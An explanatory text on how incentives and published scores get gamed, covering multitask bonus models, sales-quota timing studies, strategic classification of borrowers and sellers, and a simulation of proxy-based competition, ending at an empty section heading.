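Suppose a salesperson on a flat wage is content to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how they are split between opening accounts and checking that customers need them. The manager asks for four hours of each, and the salesperson agrees. If the day's value is the hours of selling multiplied by the hours of checking, it comes to 16. Now the manager adds a bonus for each hour of selling, which could be $1 or just one cent. Checking is just as tiring as selling but earns nothing extra, so the salesperson sells all day and the value falls to zero.

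Real staff are less extreme, because many dislike monotony or take some pride in checking. If moving one hour away from an even split bothers the salesperson as much as losing $0.50, and this discomfort grows with the square of the hours moved, then moving two hours bothers them as much as losing $2. With a bonus of $1 an hour, the salesperson moves one hour, which reduces the day's value from 16 to 15. A bonus of $2 reduces it to 12, and a bonus of $4 reduces it to zero. The flat wage is still best, though a small bonus does only a little harm. If the bonus also persuaded people to work longer, it might be worth paying.

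Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it for time become harder to measure. Before a bank sets a bonus for new accounts, it should therefore check how well it can measure everything else its salespeople do.

This may explain why firms use less incentive pay than simpler theories predict. It also fits a pattern in retail, where franchisees often have strong incentives to sell while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the premises to make more sales bears the loss in the value of the business, but a salaried manager does not. Franchising also differs from employment in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the theory.

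### A bonus on a distorted score

Holmstrom and Milgrom's salesperson does harm by neglecting one kind of useful work for another. A worker can also raise the score by doing something useless, such as opening empty accounts. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two quantities, distortion and risk. A simple version of the model shows the harm distortion does.

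A salesperson chooses an amount of useful work, a₁, and an amount of padding, a₂. Useful work raises both value and score by one for each unit, while padding raises only the score:

value = a₁

score = a₁ + a₂

cost of effort = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

pay = salary + b × score

The lists of effects are f = (1, 0) for value and g = (1, 1) for the score. Because of the squares, each extra unit of an action is harder than the one before. The next unit of useful work takes effort of about a₁, and the next unit of padding about a₂. An extra unit of either earns b, so the salesperson does more of both until a₁ = a₂ = b.

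The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of effort:

surplus = b − ½(b² + b²) = b − b²

The salary only determines how the bank and the salesperson split this surplus. The bank can't avoid the cost of padding, because it has to offer enough total pay to make the job worth taking.

| Bonus rate, b | Value | Padding | Score | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
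| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.56 | −0.31 |

The best rate is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25. A rate of 1 gives no surplus, although the salesperson does twice as much useful work. A manager who looked only at value would keep raising the bonus, because value increases all the way down the table. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have argued that competition for talented staff can also push bonuses too high.

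If the score ignored padding, the salesperson would do none, and the surplus would be b − ½b². A rate of 1 would then give the largest surplus, 0.5, so distortion costs the bank half of what it could have gained.

That half comes from the angle between f and g. On a graph with useful work on one axis and padding on the other, f points along the useful-work axis and g points 45 degrees away from it. At the best bonus rate, the surplus equals the undistorted surplus times the squared cosine of this angle. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, and its square is one half. The length of g doesn't matter, because if the bank counted every account twice, it could halve the bonus rate and leave employees' pay and incentives the same.

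The angle depends on how easy padding is. Suppose a given amount of padding takes a quarter as much effort as before, so the salesperson does four units of it for each unit of useful work. With both actions measured in units that take equal effort, the angle widens to about 63 degrees. The best bonus rate falls to 0.2, and the surplus at that rate falls to 0.1.

Padding can also destroy value, as the unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo did. If each unit takes k away from value, and the salesperson does m units of padding for each unit of useful work, then

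value = b − kmb = b(1 − km)

A bonus therefore reduces value whenever km is greater than 1. When padding was a fixed trait, selecting the top scorers reduced value if k times the variance of padding was greater than the variance of ability. The two conditions have the same form, but m depends on how readily staff respond to pay, not on how much they differ. So selection can't reduce value at a bank whose staff are all alike, but a badly chosen bonus can still reduce it a great deal.

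### Noise is a separate problem

Luck also makes a score less useful for setting pay, because staff who dislike uncertain income will demand a higher salary if their bonus depends on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the extra salary is ½rb²σ², where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, b is the bonus per point of score, and σ² is the variance of the luck in the score.

If a score is unaffected by padding but contains enough luck to make rσ² equal to 1, the surplus is b − ½b² − ½b², or b − b², the same as for the distorted score with no luck. The best rate is again 0.5 and the best surplus again 0.25. The manager should still respond differently in the two cases, because averaging a count over several months reduces the luck in it, which allows a bigger bonus, but does not reduce padding.

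Branch profit has little distortion, because empty accounts do not raise it, but it is a very noisy measure of one salesperson's work. The number of accounts opened has little noise but high distortion, because empty accounts do raise it. Before the bank pays for accounts, nobody has a reason to pad the count, so it may track value almost perfectly. A high correlation in data from before a metric affects pay is therefore poor evidence that the metric is safe to pay on.

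Researchers usually test whether employers adjust pay to noise by checking whether firms use less incentive pay where outcomes are more uncertain. Prendergast (2002) argued in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* that studies had found little evidence that they do.

### What thresholds and deadlines add

Baker's salesperson earns the same amount for every account. Many sales schemes instead pay a bonus for reaching a quota, or a higher commission rate once sales pass some level in a quarter. Someone just short of the threshold has a strong reason to make one more sale, while someone far below it has almost none. Staff also have a reason to care about when a sale happens.

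Suppose a software company pays a commission of 5% on the first $1 million of a salesperson's quarterly sales and 10% on anything above it. A salesperson who expects to sell $1 million in each of the next two quarters will earn $100,000 in total. If they persuade a customer to sign a $500,000 deal one quarter early, they will sell $1.5 million in the first quarter and $0.5 million in the second, and earn $125,000 in total.

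The customer may want something in return. If the salesperson offers a 10% discount, the deal shrinks to $450,000, and total commission is still $120,000. The company loses $50,000 in revenue and pays $20,000 more in commission for a sale it would have made anyway.

The same scheme rewards gambling. A salesperson who sells exactly $1 million in a quarter earns $50,000. One who has an even chance of selling $0.5 million or $1.5 million earns $62,500 on average, though average sales are the same. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, studied workers who can freely add this kind of risk. If such a worker is indifferent to risk and the firm can't fine them for bad results, a constant commission rate earns the firm the most profit, because the worker then gains nothing by gambling. They also found that similar reasoning applies when workers can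 move output from one period to another.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, looked for these effects in the sales of American manufacturers between 1985 and 1992. Salespeople's and executives' pay often depends on results for the fiscal year, but a peak in sales in December might only reflect Christmas. Oyer could separate the effect of the fiscal year's end from that of the holiday season because companies end their fiscal years in different months.

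After adjusting for calendar seasonality, Oyer found that firms sold most at the end of their fiscal year and least at the beginning. Price changes over the fiscal year and differences between industries also fit the theory.

The dip at the start of the year would appear if salespeople had brought sales forward into the previous year, but also if they had worked harder before the deadline and then rested. In the second case, some of the extra sales might be real gains. Researchers can't easily tell from company-level figures whether salespeople moved a sale or made one that would otherwise not have happened.

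### The cost of closing a deal this quarter

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied individual salespeople's deals at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the expensive programs that large organisations run on. The vendor's commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more within a period. The same deal could therefore earn the salesperson much more in one quarter than in another, although it was worth about the same to the company.

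Larkin compared prices in quarters when a salesperson had a financial incentive to close a deal with prices in quarters when they did not. Salespeople were good at timing deals to suit the commission scheme, and they agreed to significantly lower prices when closing would pay them more. Larkin estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

Larkin's checks ruled out one innocent explanation for the discounts, price discrimination, in which a company deliberately charges less to customers who would not pay the full price. The estimate is still not the net cost of the scheme, because accelerating commissions may also make people work harder or attract better salespeople. The scheme would be worthwhile if it brought in enough extra business to cover the discounts, compared with whatever the vendor would have used instead.

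Thresholds also affect how managers treat their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and give them lower quotas, presumably because even a weak salesperson makes some sales before the deadline. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. Gaming by managers can therefore change who stays in the firm, which would look like lenient selection in staffing records.

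Larkin and Benson both used records of what staff did under existing schemes, whereas Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) ran an experiment, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*. They randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either after the results were in, as usual, or in advance, with the money to be returned if they missed their targets. There were strong signs that paying in advance did harm, although the estimates were imprecise. Some behavioural economists had expected it to help, because people would work harder to avoid losing money they already had. Pierce and colleagues explain that paying in advance can do harm by increasing the incentive to game. This suggests that how much people mind missing a target can depend on when a bonus is paid, as well as on its size.

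### Stakes without a bonus

People may work to raise a score even when no money depends on it. At a leading enterprise software vendor, the top 10% of salespeople each year joined a "Sales Club". Members got a company-wide email from the chief executive and a gold star on their business cards, but no cash. In *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, Larkin used the vendor's commission scheme to estimate that the award was worth about $30,000 to them. Salespeople knew how close they were to the cut-off, so they could weigh the award against the commission they would earn by timing a deal differently.

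More recently, an Amazon employee built a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's platform for developing software with AI. Much of the count came from tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that staff were running AI agents on trivial tasks to raise their totals. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway.

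Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had deliberately cheated to climb the rankings, and one had done so after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. These admissions establish intent, which sales figures can't do, but they don't show how many people cheated. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was a test version that only some employees used.

The model of padding helps explain why such weak rewards were enough. An employee can leave an agent running during lunch, so padding takes almost no effort (m is large), while Amazon pays for the computing (k is above zero). This combination is the most likely to make an incentive harmful.

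Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May. In its official announcement, the company said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that it had created extra costs and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

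Meta had a similar leaderboard, also built by an employee, which ranked its roughly 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. By July, many companies were losing enthusiasm for high token use because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

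Amazon still measures AI use. In October, Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer, sent the company's software engineers a memo titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz would prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. Some teams have therefore used token counts, adoption of AI tools or the number of code changes. Terkowitz calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that making them targets could increase costs and complexity, but also says that they correlate well with the outputs that matter.

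That correlation is weaker support than it may seem, because good teams may have adopted AI earlier, and token counts could still rank teams correctly while everyone wastes tokens. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports some more useful advice from Terkowitz, that managers should look at the top and bottom tenth of AI users on their teams, ask the lightest users why they use it so little, and find out whether the heaviest users are producing correspondingly more.

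### When a distorted bonus is worth paying

An incentive can be worthwhile even if employees game it. At the best bonus rate in Baker's model, the salesperson puts half of their effort into padding, but the surplus is still 0.25, compared with zero when there is no bonus. Any rate between 0 and 1 is better than no bonus. An employer who abolished the bonus after discovering the padding would also lose the useful work.

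Some behaviour that looks like gaming may be efficient. A discount at the end of a quarter is a waste if the customer was about to buy anyway, but it may be sensible if a rival was about to win the deal. A company that urgently needs cash may benefit from receiving an order a month early. The salesperson is gaming the metric if the score rises without a matching gain to the employer, and a sales chart cannot show whether that happened.

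In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that reward systems that look foolish can help them do so. A police department, for instance, may need its officers to do practical work that resembles social work. The argument is a useful warning against judging a metric by an organisation's mission statement, but it could excuse almost any scheme unless someone can name the second goal and show that the reward serves it. Such a goal would be hard to find in the case of the insurance company's overpaid claims.

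Encouraging people to try something new is a more plausible second goal. In Roytburg's article, Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's incentives for AI use but said that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. That is only one engineer, and Bosworth did not choose him at random. Still, if counting tokens gets enough people to learn a valuable tool, a firm might reasonably tolerate some waste for a few months. The argument gets weaker once most of them have learned it, because the count then rewards little except volume.

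In Baker's model some bonus is best, while in Holmstrom and Milgrom's the best bonus can be zero, mainly because the models differ in what the bonus displaces. In Baker's example, padding is tiring but takes no time from useful work, so a small bonus adds useful work even if the salesperson would already do some for a flat wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the same hours, so a bonus can make the firm lose work it was already getting.

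Looking at how salespeople spend their day can therefore help the branch manager decide whether to offer a bonus for new accounts. If only the salespeople check whether customers need an account, and each check leaves less time to open accounts, a flat wage may well be best. If another department does the checking and the salespeople have a few idle hours in the afternoon, a modest bonus is probably worth paying, even though some of the new accounts will be empty.

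## Predicting how borrowers, sellers and applicants respond to a published score

It is harder to redesign a credit score or a seller's star rating than to rewrite an employee's bonus contract, because many lenders or shoppers act on the same number. The people being scored have the most reason to study how the score works, and they often learn what raises it. Borrowers open and close accounts to improve their credit scores, and some online sellers pay for fake reviews.

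### A game with two moves

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues treat it as a game with two moves in *Strategic Classification* (2015). First, the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person reads the rule and decides whether to spend money or effort changing what the evaluator will see. The evaluator wants to accept the people who deserved it before anyone changed anything, while each person wants to be accepted with as little money or effort as possible.

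In their example, the number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Since the evaluator moves first, it can plan for the response. Suppose a lender's loans are worth making to anyone with a true score of at least 10, so it sets the pass mark at 10. Passing is worth 3 to an applicant, and each point costs 1 to fake. Applicants will therefore fake up to three points, and everyone whose true score is 7 or more passes. (This assumes that applicants who would only break even go ahead. In Hardt and colleagues' version they stay put.)

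The lender can restore the sorting by raising the pass mark to 13. Adding the three points needed to pass is just worthwhile for an applicant with a true score of 10, but an applicant with a 9 would have to add four, which is not worthwhile. The table shows the result for ten applicants with true scores from 5 to 14.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score that passes | Wrong decisions | Spent on faking by undeserving applicants | Spent on faking by deserving applicants |
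|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 14 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Applicants spend a total of 6 on faking their scores, whatever the passing mark. Raising the mark from 10 to 13 shifts all of that spending from people who don't deserve a loan to people who do. An applicant with a true score of 10 now has to spend 3 to get a loan worth 3 to them, so they gain nothing by applying.

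### Who pays for accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues call this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). They define it as the average amount a deserving person would have to spend to pass, whether or not they choose to. In the example, the burden is 0 with a pass mark of 10, 0.2 with 11, 0.6 with 12 and 1.2 with 13.

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general. If an evaluator starts from the rule that would be best without gaming, any change that makes its decisions more accurate under gaming also increases the social burden. The proof assumes that looking better always takes more effort or money, and that looking worse takes none. An evaluator that cares about applicants might therefore accept some mistakes and set the mark at 11 or 12. They give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who most need help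 may find it hardest to meet a strict test, but false claims use up aid that others need.

A higher mark can also hurt some groups more than others. Suppose each faked point costs a second group of applicants 2, perhaps because they have less money or less free time. They will fake one point at most, so a mark of 13 rejects those with true scores of 10 and 11, who deserve to pass. A mark of 11 would sort this group correctly but let in members of the first group with true scores of 8 and 9, so no single mark works for both groups.

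Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to illustrate unequal burdens. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the threshold would therefore increase the burden on black borrowers more, even if each point were equally hard for everyone to gain. Milli and colleagues assumed how hard a point is to gain and did not observe anyone trying to raise a score, so the size of the difference is hypothetical.

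### Muddled information

When some people can game a score more easily than others, a high score may indicate merit or skill at gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done anyway. Each additional user of a score can make it less informative for existing users. For example, if landlords started to check a credit score that only banks had used, borrowers would have more reason to game it, and banks might learn less from it.

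What should an evaluator do about this? In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out how much weight to give such a score. In a simple version of their model, an agent's score depends on the weight w that the evaluator gives it:

score = natural score + w × gaming ability

The evaluator wants to match each agent's treatment, such as the size of a loan, to their natural score. It multiplies the score by w and adds a constant to correct for the average amount of gaming. If natural score and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is

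(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| Weight, w | Share of variation in scores that comes from natural scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

An evaluator that estimated the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game the score would get 1. At that weight, agents game so much that the evaluator does no better than it would by ignoring the score. If the evaluator keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, the weight will eventually settle at 0.68, where each new estimate equals the weight already in use.

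Yet a weight of 0.59 is better than 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no harm, because 0.68 is already the best use of the data that agents are producing, and it improves the data by reducing gaming. But the evaluator must commit to 0.59, because data collected at that weight will seem to justify raising it to 0.74.

A large platform may be able to do that. Competing banks probably can't, because a bank that ignores useful information will lose business to rivals that use it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might then have reason to intervene.

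In this example, underweighting reduces the error by only about 9% compared with a weight of 0.68, so most of the benefit comes from no longer relying on the original data. The gain can be much larger when the people best at gaming the score are also the least deserving, as might happen if sellers who buy reviews also sell worse products.

Evidence from Brazil goes against the prediction that higher stakes make scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when university places were at stake, as you would expect if wealthier students prepared more. But the scores also predicted students' performance at university better.

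One possible reason is that the ability to prepare for a test is useful at university. Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about what they call gaming ability. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the people who respond most to a score are also better at what the evaluator values.

### Scores that set prices and scores that set ranks

In a recent theoretical paper, *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers find that making a score harder to game can increase gaming when the score determines a price, such as a wage or an interest rate. People have more reason to game a score that the market trusts, and a small improvement to a very bad score can increase trust faster than it reduces the opportunity to game.

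Suppose a credit score equals true creditworthiness plus e times the sum of a borrower's knack for gaming and the hours they spend on it, so a higher e means gaming moves the score more. Creditworthiness and knack are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and borrowers all spend about the same number of hours. Lenders estimating creditworthiness then give the score a weight of 1/(1 + e²), so an hour of gaming raises their estimate by e/(1 + e²). If the score instead decides who gets a fixed number of places, the benefit of an hour depends on how many standard deviations it raises someone's score, which is e/√(1 + e²).

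| Points gained per hour of gaming, e | Weight lenders give the score | Reward per hour when the score sets a price | Gain per hour when it sets a rank, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Halving e from 4 to 2 makes gaming more profitable for borrowers, because lenders start to rely on the score. Further reductions discourage gaming only once e falls below 1. For a university with a fixed number of places, every reduction in e discourages gaming. Gans and Kominers find the same contrast: making scores less gameable never backfires where they assign places by rank.

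### Faking and real improvement

A borrower can raise a credit score by paying off debts, and a seller can raise a rating by sending better goods. The analysis so far has assumed that agents can change only how they look. If the applicants in the pass-mark example had earned their extra three points through real improvements, the lender would have no reason to object, and a mark of 13 might produce better borrowers.

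Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can get people to improve instead of faking improvement. They conclude that it can't if people could get better measured results by moving effort from the wanted action to unwanted ones.

Suppose a platform scores a seller on reviews and on how few customers return their goods, and the seller has one spare hour. Spending it on better packaging raises each measure by 2. Spending it on buying fake reviews raises the review measure by 3, and spending it on obstructing returns raises the returns measure by 3. If the platform uses only one measure, the seller will cheat on it. If it adds the two measures with equal weight, packaging raises the score by 4 and either trick raises it by 3, so the seller will improve the packaging.

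But suppose each trick raises its measure by 5. Half an hour on each then raises both measures by 2.5, which is more than packaging raises either one. The seller will cheat whatever weights the platform chooses, so the platform would have to make cheating harder or find a measure that the tricks don't affect.

Publishing a scoring rule can sometimes help evaluators by encouraging real effort. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) separates features that cause good results from those that merely correlate with them. Publishing the rule has much the same effect as giving less weight to the merely correlated features. Agents then compete harder on the causal features, which better agents can improve more easily. This only works if the evaluator has some causal features, and a lender using mobile phone records may have none.

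### Mortgages that lenders planned to sell

American mortgage lenders exploited what credit scores left out. Under securitisation, a lender sells its loans to investors, who see a few reported facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender may know more, for instance that the borrower's job is likely to end soon. It has good reason to use that information if it keeps the loan, but much less if it sells the loan, because investors won't pay for information they can't see.

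Suppose half of the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. If lenders reject the applicants with insecure jobs, 5% of their loans to people with this score will default. If the lenders then start selling their loans and accept everyone, the default rate will rise to 15%. A statistical model based on the earlier loans would still predict 5%, so it would be wrong even though no borrower had faked anything.

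Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found this pattern in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, using data on securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly based interest rates only on the facts they reported to investors, and a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default. A default model fitted to a period of low securitisation systematically predicted too few defaults in a period of high securitisation among the borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most.

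Falling house prices also caused defaults, but they don't explain why interest rates had stopped reflecting what lenders knew. Lenders responded to the score by changing whom they lent to. An evaluator looking only for borrowers with false documents would have missed that change.

### The Kenyan experiment

Lenders in Kenya use phone activity data to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a scoring rule could account for such gaming in advance. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity, but not what people said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people based on its predictions of characteristics such as income or intelligence.

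The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks, the app paid people the same amount whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour.
2. In others, it paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each evening text. This showed how hard each behaviour was to fake.
3. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it judged to be, say, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a "strategy-robust" one, and either told them the formula or kept it secret.

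The standard rule came from LASSO, a common statistical method that picks a few useful predictors on the assumption that behaviour will stay the same. The robust rule used weights chosen to predict well after people had responded to them.

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. According to estimates in the paper's online appendix (2026), a reward of half a cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 14 more texts a week but make only one more call. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text.

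Telling people the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse, but the robust rules only 9.3% worse. The robust rules therefore reduced the loss from disclosing the formula by about 59%, but the standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it.

The robust approach also avoids a danger of repeated retraining. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it, while the robust rule had an error of about 7 both times. Retraining the standard rule produced one that looked good on the new data but then failed too, and further retraining kept alternating between two bad rules. Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how badly things can go. In other cases, such as Frankel and Kartik's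 model, retraining does settle on a stable rule.

The field results are more modest than the simulation. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income even before anyone had a reason to game the app, so it was never a good way to tell who was rich. It's also unclear how well the result would apply to loans, where far more money is at stake and people have months to experiment.

### What agents and evaluators need to know

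In the basic model, agents know the rule exactly and both sides know how hard it is to fake. In Kenya, people who were asked to act like high earners without seeing the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, both of which were the wrong direction. People who had seen the formula moved the right way. The changes were too noisy to confirm either pattern, but they suggest that a secret rule can confuse people who want to game it.

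Secrecy may not last, though. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who shared tips in private chat groups about gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a pass mark gradually as applicants learn to game the score, because a high mark burdens honest applicants before there is much gaming to prevent.

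Keeping the rule secret can also defeat a pass mark that was raised to offset gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that even small errors in agents' guesses about a hidden rule can make such a classifier fail completely. Suppose the lender sets its mark at 13 but applicants believe it is 12. Those with true scores of 10 and 11 fake their way to 12 and fail. Those with a true score of 12 see no need to fake, so they fail too. The lender makes three wrong decisions, as many as if it had left the mark at 10, but now all three are rejections of people who deserved to pass.

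When an evaluator wants real improvement, people must also know what causes it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to cases where people may not fully understand the rule or how one action affects another. A borrower might know that lower debt raises a credit score but not whether closing an old account will help.

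Evaluators need to know how hard each measure is to fake, but few can run an experiment like the one in Nairobi. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. They generally thought faking was easier than it was, but their estimates of how hard each measure was to fake correlated at 0.75 with the experimental results. A lender could therefore ask its own staff which measures are easiest to fake and give those less weight before publishing a score.

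## Predicting the result when selection and gaming act together

A firm that pays bonuses on a metric usually also uses it to decide whom to promote and dismiss. Selection and gaming then affect the same staff, and one can raise value while the other lowers it.

### Variation and effort

In the earlier model, a salesperson's score is A + G and value is A − kG, where A is ability, G is padding and k is the harm each padded account does. If ability and padding are unrelated and both follow normal curves, keeping only the top scorers changes mean value by

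selection intensity × (Var(A) − k Var(G)) / standard deviation of score

Now suppose the manager keeps everyone and pays b for each point of score. Staff respond with x units of extra useful work, which takes effort worth ½c_A x², and y units of extra padding, which takes ½c_G y². As in Baker's model, they do more of each until one more unit takes effort of b, so x = b/c_A and y = b/c_G. Mean value changes by x − ky, which is

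b × (1/c_A − k/c_G)

Selection depends on how much people already differ, and gaming depends on how hard each action is. The table compares two hypothetical branches in which k is 1.

| Branch | Var(A) | Var(G) | c_A | c_G | Effect of keeping the top 10% | Effect of a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding is rare but easy | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | +1.18 | −1.50 |
| Padding is habitual but hard to increase | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.18 | +0.38 |

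In the first branch, staff have had little reason to pad their numbers, so high scorers are mostly good salespeople, but a bonus would produce four empty accounts for every good one. In the second branch, some staff have always padded their numbers, and selecting high scorers favours them. A bonus there would mostly produce useful work, because extra padding is difficult.

A manager who does both can't add the two effects, because a bonus also changes how much staff differ. Suppose some staff in the first branch find padding easier than others, so 1/c_G has an average of 4 and a variance of 4. A bonus of 0.5 then adds an average of 2 padded accounts per person, with a variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1. Var(G) rises from 0.25 to 1.25, which is more than Var(A).

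Before the bonus, keeping the top 10% would have raised mean value by 1.18, but with the bonus in place it lowers mean value by 0.29. The combined effect of selection and the bonus is −1.79, whereas adding the separate forecasts would have given −0.32. The people kept also pad more accounts in response to the bonus, averaging 3.2 each compared with 2 across the whole branch.

### A simulation with both mechanisms

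*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates agents who respond to a metric and also copy one another's practices. Braganza gives the agents a motive to succeed, which Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories lacked, and in some runs also makes them value the target.

Each agent has a practice angle, which describes what its way of working is aimed at. At 0° it aims purely at the score. In the main runs, a practice aimed purely at the target has an angle of 45°. An agent's results are

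score = effort × cos(angle)

value = effort × cos(45° − angle)

With an effort of 10, an agent at 0° scores 10 and produces a value of 7.1, while an agent at 45° scores 7.1 and produces a value of 10. The proxy is imperfect but still useful, because the agent at 0° produces 71% of the value that the same effort could produce.

Competition, c, is the share of agents who count as losers. If c is 0.9, only the top 10% of scores are above what Braganza calls the survival threshold. In each time step, the 100 agents take turns to adjust their effort, weighing three things:

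- How they feel about their score. Following prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, each further point above or below the threshold matters a little less than the last, and a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases.
- Intrinsic motivation, which is the satisfaction they get from the value they produce.
- The burden of working, which is effort squared divided by talent. More talented agents therefore find the same effort easier.

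Each loser then has a 10% chance of being replaced by a newcomer. The newcomer copies the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner, with a typical error of 2°, but has its own talent.

Braganza first ran the model for 100 steps without intrinsic motivation. Both score and value were highest when competition was about 0.6. Agents had little reason to work hard when competition was lower, and many fell so far behind that they gave up when it was higher. The first to give up were often agents whose practices favoured the target, even talented ones, because they needed more effort for each point of score. Some of these agents produced more value than many of the winners.

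The best level of competition, 0.6, depends on the model's assumptions, so it shouldn't be used to decide how many staff to threaten. When Braganza switched copying off, the best level was still about 0.7, so the peak comes mostly from discouragement. The peak disappeared in a version where feelings changed linearly with the score and agents copied others in proportion to their scores. The best level also depends on the proxy. When practices aimed purely at the score did nothing for the target, the score still peaked at about 0.6, but value peaked at a much lower level of competition, so an evaluator who saw only scores would have set competition too high.

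### Why choice doubled the practice angle

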